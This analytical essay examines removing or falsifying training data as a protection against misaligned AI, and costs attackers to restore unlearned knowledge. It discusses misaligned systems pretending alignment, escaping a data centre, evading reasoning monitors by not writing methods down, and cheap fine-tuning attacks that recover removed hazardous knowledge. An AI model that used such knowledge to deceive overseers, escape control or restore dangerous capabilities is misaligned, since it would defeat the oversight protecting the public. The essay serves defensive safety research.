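Roger makes the most detailed case for removing information as a protection against misaligned systems. His argument depends on how hard each kind of information is to rediscover. He puts biology and most facts about the system's own situation among the hardest, because biology depends on experiments and those facts depend on events, which makes both hard to work out by thinking alone. He therefore expects removing them to help even against a system that reasons well in ways its developers can't read.

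He thinks a system could probably rediscover other things, given enough time to think:

- how a misaligned system could gain power, and why it might pretend to be aligned;
- known types of software vulnerability;
- known methods of persuasion;
- known prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

Removing a model's knowledge of methods of deception would still help if developers monitor the reasoning it writes down before it acts. A model that remembers a method can use it without writing about it, while one that has to invent a method may need to work it out in writing, where a monitor can notice. Models that do research on these dangers would keep the knowledge.

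False information could have a similar effect. Roger imagines a system trying to break out of a data centre when 90% of the vulnerabilities it has learned about are fake. If it tries one at random, it has a 90% chance of failing and probably exposing itself. But when O'Brien and colleagues added two sets of rewritten biology papers to the training data, one with subtle errors and one with obvious errors, they found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Training on the false papers often raised the models' scores. The papers may have taught the models enough about the subject to exploit cues in the questions, and they probably did not form a coherent false account.

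Removing knowledge from a model can also weaken other protections. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of software vulnerabilities may fail to notice them in new code, including its own. They also suggest that a model that has lost one route to a dangerous chemical might find another that is harder to detect, though they report no experiment showing this.

Roger names two abilities that removing knowledge from a model cannot take away. The first is using permitted knowledge for a forbidden purpose. If a model is allowed to help students with hacking exercises, the same knowledge will help a criminal, and the developer usually can't tell which of them is asking. The second is rediscovering missing facts or learning them from the context. Roger expects this ability to grow until removal no longer helps against radically superintelligent systems.

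Usable information depends on V, the family of methods available to a system, and V grows as the system's reasoning improves. A forbidden fact that the remaining science implies can then become usable even if the developer leaves out the same data. A system that can run experiments or search the web isn't limited to the information in its weights.

Roger hopes that removal would help during a critical period when systems are already dangerous and very useful but still can't rederive everything. Models have improved considerably since he wrote, and it is unclear how long that period will last or whether it is already ending for some subjects.

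Roger and his critics disagree less than they might seem to. Bogen and colleagues reject the idea that unlearning could produce a model that does "everything but X". They argue that AI models are like personal computers, which can't be kept from ever running a harmful program without giving up what makes them useful. Roger doesn't claim that removal can produce such a model. His proposal is most plausible for specific facts that other knowledge doesn't imply, and the objection is strongest for abilities that follow from common knowledge.

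### Defining ignorance by cost

If safety only requires that knowledge be hard to obtain, one could define ignorance by the difficulty itself. Let C(M) be the least that an attacker must spend, in money, time and expertise, to get a reliable answer with the help of model M. The contribution of the unlearned weights is then

saving = C(retrained model) − C(unlearned model).

Suppose it costs $100,000 to teach the method to a model trained without the data, and $500 to restore it in the unlearned model. The unlearned model's weights save the attacker $99,500, so by this definition the model is far from ignorant. If both cost $100,000, the saving is zero, even if a trace of the method survives in the last decimal place of some weight. The definition therefore ignores traces that nobody can use, and it doesn't require imagining a world in which biology is different.

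*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measures something similar in units of computation.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removes medical content from the training data token by token, then estimates how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For models with 1.8 billion weights, it would need about one seven-thousandth of the computation the filtered model used, and the gap widened with more training computation. But this comparison only measures how slowly a model learns medicine from text with the medical content removed, and an attacker who has medical textbooks can train on those instead.

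The number of training steps is a poor measure of cost for such an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues admit that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. Their own 10,000-step attack took 17 hours on two processors, or about $140 at an assumed $4 per processor-hour. They think good training data may be the real obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, but they add that nobody yet understands well how effort spent on such data affects an attack's success.

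If one well-funded group restores the knowledge and publishes the resulting weights, everyone else can download them instead of repeating the work. A developer therefore has to consider the most capable attacker who might publish, as well as the typical one.

A comparison with a retrained model can be falsely reassuring. If the retained data imply a fact, as the anniversary page implies the WHO's founding year, both models may give it in answer to a single question. The saving is then zero even though the fact is unprotected. For a hazardous method, the developer also needs a minimum for C(unlearned model) itself. That minimum depends on what else the attacker could use, since making a model forget something protects little when the same information is in any library.

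Knowledge that is hard to recover isn't necessarily gone, either. Deeb and Roger object to measuring relearning time partly because some methods are designed to slow fine-tuning. Such a method could increase the measured time while leaving every fact in place, and someone who found a better learning rate could then recover the facts quickly. Similarly, an outsider could need a great deal of effort to exploit the password-protected model, while an employee who knows the password would need almost none.

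For a misaligned system, the difficulty of obtaining a missing fact should be measured by the reasoning and searches required and the risk that someone notices, not by money. A suppressed fact may present no difficulty if the system can use it whenever it has a reason to.

Nobody can measure C(M) directly, because it is defined by whichever possible attack needs the fewest resources. Each successful attack gives an upper limit on C(M), but a failed attack gives no lower limit. The known upper limit can therefore only fall as people find better attacks, and anyone who kept a copy of the published weights can still attack them.
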